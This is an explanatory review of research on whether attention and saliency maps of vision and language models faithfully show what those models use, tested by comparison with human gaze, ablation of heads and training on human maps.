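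The two models with LSTMs matched gaze best among the trained models, although their maps were almost flat. They spread attention over the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 patches, whereas people's gaze covered the equivalent of 26. Correlation ignores this difference, because patches with weights of 0.0052 and 0.0050 rank in the same order as patches with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. When the weights are nearly equal, the model's mixture of features is close to a plain average of the whole image, so making the weights exactly equal might change the captions very little, though the researchers didn't test this. Averaging the weights over all the words in a caption flattens the maps somewhat, but a short caption could hardly produce such flat maps if the weights for each word were sharply focused.

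For models with many attention heads, Christian and colleagues reported the single head that best matched human gaze. They chose the head using some of the photographs and scored it on others, so the scores don't just reflect a lucky choice among many heads. But the captions may not depend on the head that best matches gaze.

Which model counts as most human-like also depends on what is measured in people. The researchers used the maps to predict brain activity in eight other people who had looked at different photographs. Among the models with a convolutional network, the one with a transformer produced maps that matched gaze less well than those of the one with an LSTM, but predicted this brain activity better.

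### Matching gaze when the goal changes

Some models, like people, favour different parts of a picture when their task changes. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B on 4,887 photographs. Zhang told the models either to search for an object or to view the picture to prepare for a memory test. The models replied with the coordinates of places they would examine, and Zhang turned these into maps. Two groups of ten people had already done the corresponding tasks with the same pictures.

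The stricter test used 2,413 photographs that didn't contain the object, so a model couldn't match people simply by locating it. These are the average Pearson correlations:

| Model and its instruction | With people searching | With people viewing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, search | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, search | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.27 | 0.42 |

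Each model matched human gaze better when it had the same goal as the people. A fixed centre map could not produce this pattern, because it would stay the same under both instructions. Zhang's explanation is that the models have learned where objects usually are. Neither model was trained specifically on gaze.

These maps show the places listed in the models' outputs, which may not be the places that determined their answers. Zhang notes that Qwen's written reasoning often stated that the object was absent before listing where such an object might be. In those cases the list resembles the places a person would search, but it doesn't show how Qwen reached its conclusion. The order of the points was also almost unrelated to the order of people's fixations during search.

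Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. These maps showed the same pattern but mostly matched gaze less well. When the object was absent, Qwen's search map had a correlation of 0.21 with the gaze of people searching and 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Zhang had chosen the layers that best matched gaze on 54 other photographs. Zhang did not intervene on either kind of map, and warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism.

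### Removing the heads that resemble human gaze

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether human-like components matter, although in language models rather than vision models. People and seventeen language models completed abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. People saw the sequences as icons while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols.

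The researchers ranked each model's attention heads in several ways. One ranking used *patching*, in which they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted a head's output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Another was based on how consistently a head represented the same pattern across languages and formats. Two more were based on how closely a head's attention matched the typical profile of *novelty heads*, which attend mostly to a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, or of *repetition heads*, which attend mostly to repeated symbols.

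They then set heads to zero in the order of each ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. They also compared the attention of the top 1% of heads in each ranking with human gaze. The table shows averages over the 17 models:

| Ranking | Correlation with gaze | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty heads | 0.373 | at most 0.3 |
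| Effect on the answer | 0.180 | 42.6 |
| Representation of the pattern | 0.054 | 20.7 |
| Repetition heads | −0.285 | 11.2 |

Removing the heads most like human gaze reduced accuracy the least. When 30% of the heads were removed in order of novelty, accuracy was about 14 points higher than when random heads were removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%. Removing 800 heads in order of their effect on the answer lowered accuracy to zero.

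Heads whose output resembled human brain activity mattered more than novelty heads, but not much. Removing them lowered the score by at most 12.8 points more than removing random heads did.

In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the correct answer. The correlation between novelty heads and gaze averaged 0.47 for those five patterns and 0.12 for the other three. People may look at the symbol that appears once because it is the answer or because it stands out. In either case, a head can attend to the correct answer without the model depending on that head.

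The heads with the largest effect on the answer also attended to that symbol in the same five patterns, so attention location alone could not separate the heads that mattered from those that didn't. Overlap with other heads may have hidden the novelty heads' role, so the experiment doesn't show that they do nothing. Pinier and colleagues say that a fairer control would remove random heads from the same layers. Still, resemblance to gaze was a poor way to find the heads on which performance depended, at least on this task. The result may not hold for images, but it is a good reason to test the gaze-like heads that Christian and colleagues selected.

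### Training models on human maps

If resembling human maps made a model's map more faithful, training models to match human maps might produce faithful ones. The main early source of human maps was *ClickMe*, a game described in *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018). Players painted the parts of a photograph that they thought were most informative about an object, while a network tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game collected 472,946 maps of 196,499 images.

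Linsley and colleagues tested the ClickMe maps by asking other people to decide quickly whether photographs contained animals. People reached their best accuracy when they saw 40% of the regions marked in ClickMe, or about 6% of all pixels. When the regions came from maps of where people look without a task, they needed the full image to reach that accuracy. The ClickMe regions are therefore sufficient for people to recognize animals. Training an attention network to match the ClickMe maps made it more accurate and made its features more like those people chose.

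Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to compare people with 84 networks. For each network they computed a gradient map, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The best-matching network reached only 38% of the human ceiling, and the average ClickMe map, which has a centre bias, did at least as well as half of the networks. Beyond a certain accuracy, agreement with people fell. The most accurate network named 85.8% of images correctly but reached 22% of the ceiling, no better than a network with 63% accuracy.

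Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with an extra penalty for differences between the networks' gradient maps and the human maps, a method they call *harmonisation*. All four became more accurate and more similar to people. A gradient map measures how a network responds to small changes in pixels, so training that changes the map also changes that response.

A model that becomes more accurate after being trained to rely on image regions people marked as important has not necessarily started to use those regions. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) tested two such training methods on models that answer questions about images. When the researchers replaced the human importance scores with random ones, accuracy improved by a similar amount, even if they drew new random scores for every pass through the data. The improvement therefore came from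 something other than the human scores.

In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models to match the gaze of people wearing cameras. The models' descriptions of what the wearer would do next improved by up to 11%, and their descriptions of current activities by around 7%. The baseline models were trained without gaze, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gaze being correct.

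*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, from April 2026, tunes a vision transformer on maps from SALICON, a collection that uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye tracking. A control network received the same maps but paired with the wrong photographs. The correctly trained network matched human maps better than both the control and the original network on all five measures. It also began to favour small objects over large ones, as people do, while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

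The training explains much of this combination. Only the attention layers could change, and the training minimised the sum of two quantities:

difference from the original network's final class token + difference between the attention rollout map and the human map

The training rewarded the network for changing its map while keeping its class token, and therefore its answers, the same. If the two networks also respond alike when part of an image is hidden, their different maps can't be equally good guides to which parts matter. The study didn't include a removal test, so it can't show whether the more human-like map is the better guide. Its use of rollout is another reason for doubt, because rollout did worst in the removal tests by Su and Luo and by Shen.

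The same approach failed with a convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps. Their correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Accuracy and agreement with human maps can therefore rise together, fall together or move independently, depending on the network and the training.

Faithfulness has to be tested separately from plausibility, and Hundal and colleagues note that recent work on training attention had not done this. They ran deletion and insertion tests on CAMAL, their method of training on object outlines, and its maps did better in both than maps from an earlier training method. Plausibility and faithfulness improved together in this case. Part of the gain in test scores could come from the shape of the maps, because training on outlines tends to produce compact regions, which removal tests favour. A control with equally compact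 regions in the wrong places would show how much of the gain comes from shape.

### The argument from resemblance

People who treat a match with gaze as evidence of faithfulness are relying on an argument like this:

1. People look at the regions they use.
2. The model's map marks the regions people look at.
3. A model that does the task well uses the same regions as people.
4. Therefore, the model's map marks the regions the model uses.

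The first premise, that people look at what they use, is only roughly true, because people also use peripheral vision and can look at things without noticing them. The second, that the model's attention matches human gaze, can be measured, but the match often looks stronger than it is until researchers remove the centre bias.

Only the third premise fails. Networks can do a task well using cues that people would ignore, such as the hairstyles that Grad-CAM revealed in the classifier of doctors and nurses. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the most accurate networks relied on regions that were less like those people chose. The premise is also a claim about what the model uses, which the map was supposed to reveal. Anyone who assumes the premise doesn't need the map, and checking the premise requires intervening on the model.

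For some models and tasks, the third premise may be close to true. When Shen removed patches from images given to Qwen2.5-VL, human maps predicted the effect better than the model's own attention did. On those questions, a map that resembled the human ones would probably have been fairly faithful. But only the removal test could establish this, and its result was an average over many questions. Shen also points out that agreement with people does not guarantee faithfulness, and that disagreement does not make a model's evidence invalid.

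### What agreement can show

If a map still matches human gaze after correction for centre bias, it contains information about the particular image. It could also help predict where people will look, which is useful for designing a road sign or a web page even if the map is unfaithful.

Agreement with human gaze is more informative when training did not reward it. For example, AdaptiveNN agreed with clinicians about lung lesions after learning from diagnostic labels alone. If developers had trained it on clinicians' gaze, the same agreement might show only that the training had worked.

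*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) measures agreement between models separately from agreement with people, because two models' maps can match each other while both differ from human gaze. The models may share a cue that people don't use, or the method of making the maps may distort both in the same way.

Human gaze is most useful as a comparison after an intervention has shown that a map is faithful. Agreement then suggests that the model relies on the same parts of the image as people, and disagreement points to a cue worth investigating. If a faithful map for a gull classifier marks the water while people look at the beak, the next step is to test the classifier on gulls photographed far from water.
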